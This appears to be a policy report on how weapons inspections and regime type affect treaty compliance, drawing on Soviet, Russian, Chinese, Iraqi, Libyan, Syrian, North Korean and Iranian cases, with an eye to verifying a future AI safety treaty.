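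Schmid and colleagues expect officials in democracies to favour compliance more than officials in autocracies do, especially with treaties about social and political reform. They expect a smaller gap for technical agreements that respect states' autonomy and that most other autocracies keep. If they are right, negotiators might do better to present an AI treaty as a technical standard than as a defence of liberal values. But a 2025 conference abstract by Schmid still reported only expectations, and no results appear to have been published by early December 2026. Even good results would show officials' preferences, which may differ from their rulers' decisions, and some officials in autocracies may not dare to answer honestly.

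### What inspections would change

The finding about personalist rulers is the most likely to hold for an AI treaty with inspections. It appears in studies of threats, treaties and nuclear programmes, though Weeks worked on two of them, so they are not fully independent. Tokhi's related finding about unrestrained rulers was strongest for the nuclear treaty, which has regular inspections. Way and Weeks argue that nuclear weapons appeal to a personalist ruler partly because scientists build them, so he can become stronger without strengthening generals who might overthrow him. A powerful AI system could appeal to him for the same reason.

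Neumayer's result on reporting applies to the declarations each party would make about its data centres. Democracies might well file better ones, but this advantage would matter less if inspectors could check the declarations.

The findings on the torture convention are a poor guide to compliance with AI safety agreements. A state can opt out of inquiries by the convention's committee when it joins, and even if it doesn't, the committee needs its consent to visit. A ruler also faces little risk of prosecution while he is in power. He would have much less reason to sign an AI agreement he planned to break if inspectors could catch him within months and a supplier could then cut off his supply of chips.

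Inspections could also improve the compliance rate while making the treaty less useful. In the invented example, suppose that the prospect of inspections keeps ten of the 12 tempted autocracies from joining and makes the other two comply. All the autocratic members would then comply, up from 86%, but the treaty would restrain only two autocracies instead of six. Selling advanced chips only to members might persuade some of those ten to join.

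## Soviet, Russian and Chinese compliance with arms control

In the late 1980s the Soviet Union belonged to both the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which provided for inspections, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which did not. It destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the INF Treaty while American inspectors watched. In the same years it secretly ran the largest known biological weapons programme in history. Regime type cannot explain the difference, because the same government did both. Inspections might explain it, but Moscow also had less reason to keep the missiles.

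### A secret programme under a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which states began signing in April 1972, bans members from making or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The Soviet Union helped write it and was a member from 1975, when it took effect. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

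The Soviet government enlarged its biological weapons programme instead of closing it. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that officially made vaccines and other medicines. At its peak the whole programme employed about 60,000 people, according to Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head. He also said that one factory, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year of an order to prepare for war. Alibek later worked in American biodefence, so he had some reason to exaggerate the threat. But Russia admitted in 1992 that the offensive work had continued until March of that year.

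Biopreparat's weapons work was hard to detect because the organization also made medicines. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so satellite pictures proved little. Most employees knew only about their own part of the work, and many of the diplomats who defended the Soviet record abroad knew nothing about it. When members of the Biological Weapons Convention began exchanging declarations about their laboratories in 1987, the Soviet Union left the weapons work out of its declarations.

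An accident nearly exposed the programme in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed infected meat, and the KGB removed hospital records. American officials suspected the laboratory, but some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the official story plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to the city. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples from the authorities for more than a decade, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the anthrax. In 1994 the team reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

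Western governments learned about the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect. Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private, and in January 1991 he let their experts visit four sites. The staff had cleaned up beforehand and gave evasive answers, but the visitors still saw test chambers that made little sense for vaccine work. Alibek defected the next year, and President Boris Yeltsin banned the programme in April 1992. Russia agreed to more visits but never opened its military biological laboratories. Since 2021 the US State Department has accused Russia of still having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

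Many people in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought the Americans were cheating too. Alibek wrote that he changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured American sites and found no weapons programme. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but without inspectors the United States had no good way to prove this. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, partly because the United States rejected a proposed inspection system in 2001. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the rejection to worries about companies' proprietary information.

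### Why Moscow let inspectors count its missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Gorbachev and President Reagan signed in December 1987, banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Earlier Soviet leaders had dismissed on-site inspection as spying. Gorbachev accepted it because he wanted to spend less on the military and remove the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. He also needed the US Senate to approve the treaty, which was unlikely without strong verification. In 1986 he had already accepted inspections of military exercises on Soviet soil, which was a fairly low-risk way to try out on-site inspection.

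In mid-1988 inspectors went to each declared site and checked the number of missiles against the figures that the Soviet Union and the United States had exchanged. They then watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles, and returned to confirm that bases had closed. By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Each side could also visit declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year for three years, 15 times a year for the next five and 10 times a year for another five, or 185 visits in all. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk and checked vehicles leaving its gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

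These inspectors had no right to search undeclared sites. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had SS-23 missiles, a banned type that Moscow had supplied before signing the treaty and had not mentioned in the talks. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. Moscow replied that the missiles belonged to its allies, which had not joined the treaty. There were few of these missiles, but the inspectors had not found any of them.

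The treaty's inspections ended in May 2001, as planned, although the ban had no end date. American officials later concluded that by about 2008 Russia had begun testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. According to US intelligence, Russia exploited an exception that let countries test sea- or air-launched missiles from fixed launchers on land. Russia flew the 9M729 a long distance from a fixed launcher, then a short distance from a mobile one. Together, the tests helped Russia develop a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher.

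In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaching the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Russia denied it, and eventually said that the missile in question, the 9M729, could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed a launcher and a missile canister, but nobody could judge the range by looking at them. Russia also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The NATO allies backed the American finding, though most of the evidence was secret. In 2025 Ukraine said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukrainian targets, once from more than 1,200 kilometres away. If so, the missile could fly more than twice as far as the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold.

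The United States gave six months' notice and left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

### New START with and without its inspectors

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) came into force in February 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each government declared twice a year what weapons it had and where, and notified the other when it moved, converted or destroyed one. By early 2023 the two governments had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications and carried out 328 inspections.

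Each side could make 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. An inspection of a missile base went roughly like this:

1. The inspectors announced that they were coming but named the base only after landing in the country.
2. The base stopped moving missiles and told the inspectors how many warheads each one carried.
3. The inspectors chose a missile.
4. The crew opened its nose and put covers over the warheads, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.
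5. The inspectors compared their count with the declared number.

Although inspectors checked only one missile per visit, repeated visits could give them a good chance of finding extra warheads. If Russia had put them on a tenth of its missiles and inspectors chose missiles at random, they would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in ten visits and an 88% chance in 20.

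The United States and Russia stopped inspections under the New START treaty in March 2020 because of Covid-19. The United States tried to restart them in 2022, but Russia refused, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, blaming American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States then withheld its own. The treaty let a member withdraw with three months' notice but had no provision for remaining a member while refusing inspections, so Russia was in breach even though it acted openly.

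Russia promised to keep to the limits on weapons anyway, and it seems to have mostly done so. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes State Department reports that found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. The report on 2024 added that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. American agencies relied on remote monitoring, which could still detect fairly small changes, but with less certainty than inspections would have provided.

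In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea but did not accept, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. A State Department official explained that it had failed to curb Russia's arsenal and left out China's, according to The Washington Times (2026). By August, Moscow saw no point in making further proposals, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

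Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. As of December, the United States was not negotiating arms control with either Russia or China (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the American and Russian arsenals could nearly double if both countries fully loaded their missiles and bombers, though it thinks this highly unlikely.

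### American exits

The United States has left more arms treaties with Russia than Russia has, usually by giving notice.

| Treaty | Outside checks | Soviet or Russian conduct | American conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Satellites | Built a banned radar, then dismantled it | Withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None | Ran a secret programme until 1992 | Ended its programme in 1969, rejected inspections in 2001 |
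| INF Treaty, 1987 | Inspectors until 2001, then satellites | Destroyed its missiles, later developed the 9M729 | Destroyed its missiles, withdrew in 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Unarmed observation flights | Restricted some flights, withdrew in 2021 | Withdrew in 2020 |
| New START, 2010 | Inspectors until 2020, then satellites | Refused inspections, mostly kept the limits | Let the treaty expire without accepting Russia's offer |

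The Soviet Union broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles, by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the country, where the treaty did not allow one. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983. Moscow said for years that it was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the breach in 1989 and took the radar down. The United States kept to the treaty for 30 years but left in 2002 so that it could build defences against smaller states. Russia announced the next day that it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement on nuclear cuts that had never come into force.

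Lawful withdrawal is better for the other side than a secret breach because it allows time to prepare, but it can do as much damage to a long-term agreement. American voters did not prevent the US withdrawals from the INF Treaty and Open Skies, and neither treaty decided an election. The US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 was another warning to governments that the next president might abandon an American commitment.

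American accusations against Russia also deserve some caution, because the United States may be looking for a reason to leave a treaty. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, from the Federation of American Scientists, criticised one annual list of alleged breaches for offering little evidence. That criticism applies less to the finding on the 9M729 missile, which the Obama administration made five years before the American withdrawal, while trying to save the treaty.

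### What China has joined and what it has refused

China has not joined the treaties that would limit its nuclear arsenal, so it cannot have broken them. Its compliance record comes mainly from one treaty with regular inspections and another that has never come into force.

| Subject | China's position | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Full member since 1997 | Declared sites, through regular inspections |
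| Nuclear tests | Signed the ban in 1996, has not ratified it | Signals at monitoring stations, but no inspections |
| Size of its nuclear arsenal | Accepts no limit | Satellite pictures, but no declarations or inspections |

China has hosted hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, many of them at ordinary factories whose products could also go into weapons. Wasil and colleagues explain that any member can also demand an inspection of a suspected site. The inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification, and the suspected state cannot refuse it, but no member has ever used this power. In its report on 2021, the State Department named Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria as failing to uphold the treaty (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, 2022). The department did not name China, but it has said that it cannot certify China's compliance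 because of research on drugs and toxins with possible military uses.

China had good reasons to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Membership made it easier for its large chemical industry to trade, and the treaty obliges Japan to destroy the chemical munitions that its army left in China in 1945. The inspections also reveal little about China's main military strengths. China's membership is therefore evidence that it will let foreign inspectors into industrial sites when it benefits, but not that it would accept inspections of a weapon it wanted.

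American law also limits these inspections. The president may refuse a surprise inspection on national security grounds, and the law bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country.

China's nuclear arsenal is still much smaller than the American or Russian one. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda et al., 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production. Beijing says the United States and Russia should make deep cuts first, and calls three-way disarmament talks unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible. This is a reasonable bargaining position for the country with the smallest arsenal of the three, but it also leaves China free to keep building. In 2024 China suspended broader nuclear talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions, much as Russia tied New START to Ukraine.

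### The alleged test at Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hiding it. This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test ban, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026). China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that Washington wanted an excuse to resume its own tests. Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would start testing again.

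DiNanno said China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that a seismic station in Kazakhstan detected a tiny tremor that day, which US officials put at magnitude 2.75.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs the test ban's monitoring stations, detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. Its network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that. The CTBTO could not determine their cause from its data (CTBTO, 2026). NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found that the signal had features consistent with an explosion, but natural earthquakes can produce similar features.

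Satellite images were also inconclusive. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by Rodgers and Bermudez, compared images of one group of tunnels from March and June 2020 and found no significant change. But China could have used another part of the site, or the work might not have been visible from above.

How well a cavity hides an explosion depends on the surrounding rock. In salt, a cavity has reduced the apparent size of a test by a factor of 70. China carried out its known tests at Lop Nur in granite and other rock, where the factor would be only 20 to 40. An explosion of 300 tonnes would look like one of about 8 to 15 tonnes. The general monitoring network would probably not identify it, but experts with records of earlier tests at the same site might. The US government may also have secret evidence. When the Polish research institute PISM published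 its analysis, *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, no other government had confirmed the accusation. On the public evidence, a test is possible but far from proved.

Inspectors could settle the dispute by drilling at the site and looking for radioactive traces, but the treaty allows this only once it is in force. Nine more countries must ratify it first, including both parties to the dispute, China and the United States. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it wanted to match the American position.

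China was slow to support even remote monitoring under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty assigns China 11 stations and a laboratory, but the treaty's organisation certified the first Chinese station only in December 2016, 20 years after China signed.

In September the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments had held confidential talks about China's arsenal and suspected tests. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), citing CNN, reports that China was the first to suggest exchanging visits to nuclear facilities. The Chinese news site Guancha reports that the two sides have also discussed visits to test sites, but that the talks are informal and at an early stage. A visit to Lop Nur would be a significant change, particularly if the visitors could choose which tunnels to enter, but a visit now might reveal little about an explosion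 in 2020.

### Whether inspection made the difference

Wasil and colleagues conclude from cases like these that verification is essential. The Soviet record makes this plausible, but Moscow may have accepted inspectors for weapons it was ready to give up and avoided them for weapons it wanted. In that case, inspections may not explain why it complied.

| Situation | If inspection restrained Moscow | If Moscow already meant to comply | What happened |
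|---|---|---|---|
| A banned weapon it wanted, with no inspectors | It cheats | Does not apply | It ran a secret biological programme |
| INF inspections end on schedule in 2001 | Breaches become more likely | No change unless its interests change | The US dates banned tests from about 2008 |
| New START inspections stop in 2020 | Warhead numbers creep up | Little change | Little change, with a possible small excess in 2024 |

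The pause in inspections during the pandemic provides the clearest evidence because neither government stopped them in order to cheat. Russia apparently stayed within the limits for several years without inspections, which suggests that they were not the main reason it complied. But Russia was still exchanging data until 2023 and may have expected the inspectors to return. The United States also monitored Russia by satellite throughout, so the pause only partly tested what Russia would do unobserved.

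The INF Treaty is harder to interpret because Russia's interests had changed as well as its chance of getting caught. By 2007 Putin was complaining that countries near Russia could have missiles that Russia could not. The treaty's earlier inspections might also have missed the 9M729 missile, because inspectors could visit only declared sites.

No known case combines a weapon that Moscow badly wanted with inspectors who could go anywhere, though chemical weapons come closest. International inspectors confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of almost 40,000 tonnes. Six months later, someone used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. If Britain was right, Russia had kept a small amount of nerve agent that inspectors could not find, even though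 it had destroyed its declared stockpile. Inspection may therefore restrain large breaches much better than small ones.

Internal records could show more directly whether inspection or selection explains compliance. A record of Soviet officials proposing to hide SS-20 missiles, then dropping the plan because inspectors might find them, would show that inspection had caused compliance. If the records contained no such plan and showed that the generals thought the missiles were useless, selection would be the better explanation. Under future treaties, inspectors could run another test by making extra visits to randomly chosen declared sites and then checking all declared sites remotely. Fewer breaches at the sites that received extra visits would suggest that the visits reduced cheating, provided that the government had not simply moved it elsewhere.

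## Weapons inspections in Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran and North Korea

Several smaller autocracies have faced inspections more intrusive than any the Soviet Union accepted, usually because they had lost a war or feared one. Inspectors oversaw the destruction of large arsenals in Iraq and Syria, and found signs of hidden work in both countries as well as in Iran and North Korea. They have found it much harder to establish that nothing was left.

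| State | Promise | Access for inspectors | What came out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Give up banned weapons, 1991 | Anywhere, though officials obstructed them | Hidden programmes at first, no stockpiles by 2003 | American-led invasion, 2003 |
| Libya | Give up banned weapons, 2003 | Declared sites, by invitation | Undeclared mustard gas shells, 2011 | Destruction finished by 2018 |
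| Syria | Give up chemical weapons, 2013 | Anywhere on paper, much less in practice | Undeclared weapons and sites | Further chemical attacks, then new searches after Assad fell |
| North Korea | Declare all nuclear material, 1992 | Declared sites, but not two suspected waste stores | More plutonium work than it had declared | Withdrawal, 2003; first bomb test, 2006 |
| Iran | Limit its nuclear programme, 2015 | Constant monitoring of key sites | Limits mostly kept until 2019, but older work concealed | American withdrawal, Iranian breaches, war |

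### Why Iraq could not prove it had disarmed

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. Sanctions on Iraqi oil would stay in place until it complied. The IAEA inspected the nuclear sites, and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest.

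In its first declaration, Iraq admitted to having chemical weapons and some missiles but denied having any biological or nuclear weapons programme. In June 1991, IAEA inspectors photographed lorries carrying uranium enrichment equipment away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

That summer the government secretly destroyed the weapons it had been hiding and soon afterwards disbanded the programmes, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*. No inspectors watched and the Iraqis kept few records, so destroying the weapons also destroyed the best evidence that they were gone.

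UNSCOM then had to do something like a bank reconciliation:

weapons unaccounted for = weapons made or bought − weapons used − weapons verifiably destroyed

When a government's weapons declarations don match its records, the difference alone doesn't show whether it has hidden weapons or made a clerical error. In 1998 inspectors found an air force document suggesting that Iraq had dropped about 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran, but Iraq had declared that it used 19,500. That left 6,500 bombs unaccounted for, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, was still asking about them in January 2003. The Americans who searched Iraq after the invasion found no such stockpile.

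The same method had worked well when Iraq really was hiding something. UNSCOM found that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Baghdad then handed over hundreds of thousands of pages before he could reveal their contents.

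*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes the choice Iraq's leaders faced. If they kept denying everything, the sanctions would stay. But new revelations also made relief unlikely, because each one proved that Iraq had lied before.

Suppose an end to sanctions is worth 100 points to a ruler, and admitting more about his weapons would lose him 10 points through humiliation and exposed secrets. He should admit more only if that raises the chance of relief by more than 10 percentage points. If it would not change that chance, even a small loss is reason enough to stay quiet. Iraq had good reason to doubt that admissions would help, because in 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons.

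Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, but his officials continued to act as if they had something to hide. Braut-Hegghammer attributes much of Iraq's difficulty to principal-agent problems, which arise when a leader depends on subordinates who have their own interests and whom he cannot watch closely. In a talk at the University of Oxford, she described disagreements inside the Iraqi state about what to disclose and what to deny. An official who had spent four years hiding papers may not have believed the new order or may have feared punishment for what the papers contained.

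Even real attempts to comply could look like cheating. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell described to the Security Council an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. Powell presented this as concealment. Researchers who later studied captured Iraqi records for the US military concluded that the regime had been trying to make sure it was complying.

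A rival explanation is that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran. After his capture he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. The bluff may explain some of his behaviour after inspectors left in December 1998, but it fits badly with his 1995 order to cooperate and his decision to let inspectors return in November 2002.

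By most measures, the inspections in Iraq had succeeded. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. After the invasion, American troops found about 5,000 old chemical munitions, many of them corroded, but no active programme.

Whether better records would have prevented the war depends on why the United States invaded. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides scholars into two schools. One thinks the main reason was fear of Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists. If so, proof of disarmament might have helped prevent the war. The other thinks Washington wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If that is right, Saddam might not have been able to avoid an invasion by complying.

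### Shells that Libya left out

In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. He wanted to end years of sanctions. He also knew that his nuclear programme was no longer secret, because two months earlier Western governments had stopped a ship carrying parts for his uranium centrifuges. American and British experts began flying the nuclear equipment out of Libya in January 2004.

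Libya also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas and more than 3,500 empty bombs. It crushed the bombs within weeks, but had destroyed only about half of the mustard gas by February 2011, when a piece of equipment broke and an uprising began.

Rebels killed Gaddafi that October. The new government then told the OPCW about several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard gas, stored at Ruwagha, the desert depot that also held the declared stock. Inspectors had visited the depot before, mainly to check what Libya had declared, and the visits served that purpose.

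It isn't clear whether Gaddafi ordered the concealment or his officers lost track of the shells. Either way, he had kept very little compared with what he gave up, and nobody has found evidence that he kept a nuclear programme. Germany finished destroying Libya's remaining chemicals by early 2018. Inspectors still check former weapons plants that Libya has converted, and visited two in 2024, according to the OPCW (2024).

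### What Assad's declaration left out

Syria denied having chemical weapons until 2013, although it had developed them for more than 40 years, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the Executive Council* (2024). In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. After President Obama threatened air strikes, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to disarm instead, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September. International decisions gave inspectors the right to immediate access to any place in the country, a stronger right than they have in most states.

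The first stage went well for a country in a civil war. Syria handed over the last of its 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals in June 2014, and crews neutralised most of them on an American ship. A company in Texas destroyed the last items, 75 cylinders of hydrogen fluoride, according to The New Arab's *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'*. Inspectors also verified that all 27 declared production facilities had been destroyed.

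Ahmet Üzümcü, who then led the OPCW, was careful not to say that Syria had no chemical weapons left (The Christian Science Monitor's *Last of declared Syrian chemical weapons handed over*). His inspectors soon found traces of sarin's main ingredients in soil samples from an underground site near Homs, which Syrian officials said they had never finished building. The inspectors found none of the officials' explanations scientifically plausible. Samples from late 2020 contained a chemical warfare agent that Syria had never admitted producing, according to Global Issues' *Nearly 8 years on, ‘gaps, inconsistencies, discrepancies’ remain over Syria chemical weapons* (2021).

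According to a UN Security Council record, Bashar al-Assad's government amended its declaration 20 times but never made it believable. Inspectors raised 26 problems and resolved only seven.

The clearest evidence came from further attacks. The OPCW blamed Assad's forces for two sarin attacks on the northern town of Ltamenah in March 2017. *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) concludes that Syria had either kept some sarin or made more. International investigators have attributed nine chemical attacks to Syrian forces and three to the Islamic State group. The UK government says Assad directed at least 38 from 2013 onward.

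Inspectors' right to go anywhere in Syria was of little use once the government stopped cooperating. Syria refused to admit OPCW investigators or one of the lead experts checking its declaration. Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW investigation in 2017. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but that was a minor penalty for a ruler who thought he was fighting for his life.

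Assad fled in December 2024, and the new authorities invited the inspectors back. Fernando Arias, the OPCW's head at the time, spoke of "11 years of obstruction by the former regime" in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(c)* (2025). Syria had declared 26 locations, but more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and found chemical agents in buried barrels.

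That month they also found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. According to UN Geneva (2026), these included the type of rocket used at Ghouta. By then Syrian officials had handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents (Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under their supervision in more than a decade. Syria has also reported another production facility and a previously unknown ingredient for nerve agents, according to The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

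Cooperation has not solved every problem for inspectors in Syria. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site that the OPCW already knew about, and the Syrian army is investigating. Fighting in the region also forced inspectors to leave for several weeks in spring 2026.

President Ahmed al-Sharaa took power through a rebel offensive, not an election, so democracy does not explain his openness. He is exposing his enemy's lies and has none of his own to admit, so he does not face the cheater's dilemma. OPCW members also rewarded him early by restoring Syria's voting rights in July 2026 (Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026)), although the OPCW had reported in May that Syria's declaration was still incomplete.

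### How samples dated North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had recovered about 90 grams from damaged reactor fuel, far less than the several kilograms a bomb needs.

Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex and sent them to laboratories abroad. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the decay works like a clock that starts again each time someone separates plutonium. After *t* years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is roughly

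2^(t/14.3) − 1

or about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all its samples should have given about the same date. Instead they suggested separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also failed to match the waste that should have come from producing it.

The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not whether North Korea was hiding grams or kilograms. To find out, the IAEA asked in February 1993 to examine two suspected waste stores that American satellites had photographed. North Korea said they were military sites and refused. The next month it announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel rods without letting inspectors set aside the rods they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history.

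Later that year the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. The freeze held for eight years. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, which the inspectors at Yongbyon could not see. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

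In 1992, North Korea learned how much inspectors could discover from a few samples. It never again gave them enough access to repeat the sampling across its whole programme.

### The Iran nuclear deal

Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, but an exile group revealed in 2002 that the country was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors then found particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran blamed on contaminated equipment from abroad. After testing parts from Pakistan, the IAEA concluded in 2005 that most of the particles probably had come from abroad, which supported Iran's explanation.

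In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors could monitor the supply of uranium and the making of centrifuge parts as well as the enrichment plants, so a secret plant would have needed a secret supply chain. If Iran objected to a request to visit another site, a process lasting up to 24 days would settle the dispute.

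The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. Iran exceeded its heavy water limit twice in 2016, each time by less than a tonne, and corrected it. But President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that some limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups abroad. He did not claim that inspectors had found Iran enriching more uranium than allowed.

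Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in announced steps. It argued that the deal let it stop meeting its commitments if sanctions returned. The European parties, which had stayed in the deal, disagreed.

| | Limit under the deal | Iran just before the June 2025 war |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level of enrichment | 3.67% | 60% |
| Enriched uranium | About 200 kg | More than 9,000 kg |
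| Time needed to make enough material for one bomb | About a year | Perhaps a week or two |

Iran had a good record under the deal, but it left serious questions about its earlier nuclear work unanswered. In 2018 Israel stole an archive of Iranian nuclear documents, and inspectors following up such leads found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. The IAEA concluded in May 2025 that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in secret work until the early 2000s. On 12 June its board of governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions. The board based its finding on Iran's failure to explain this old work. The IAEA had no proof that Iran was building a bomb in 2025.

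That same day Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States joined the 12-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. UN sanctions returned in September 2025. Another war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear sites.

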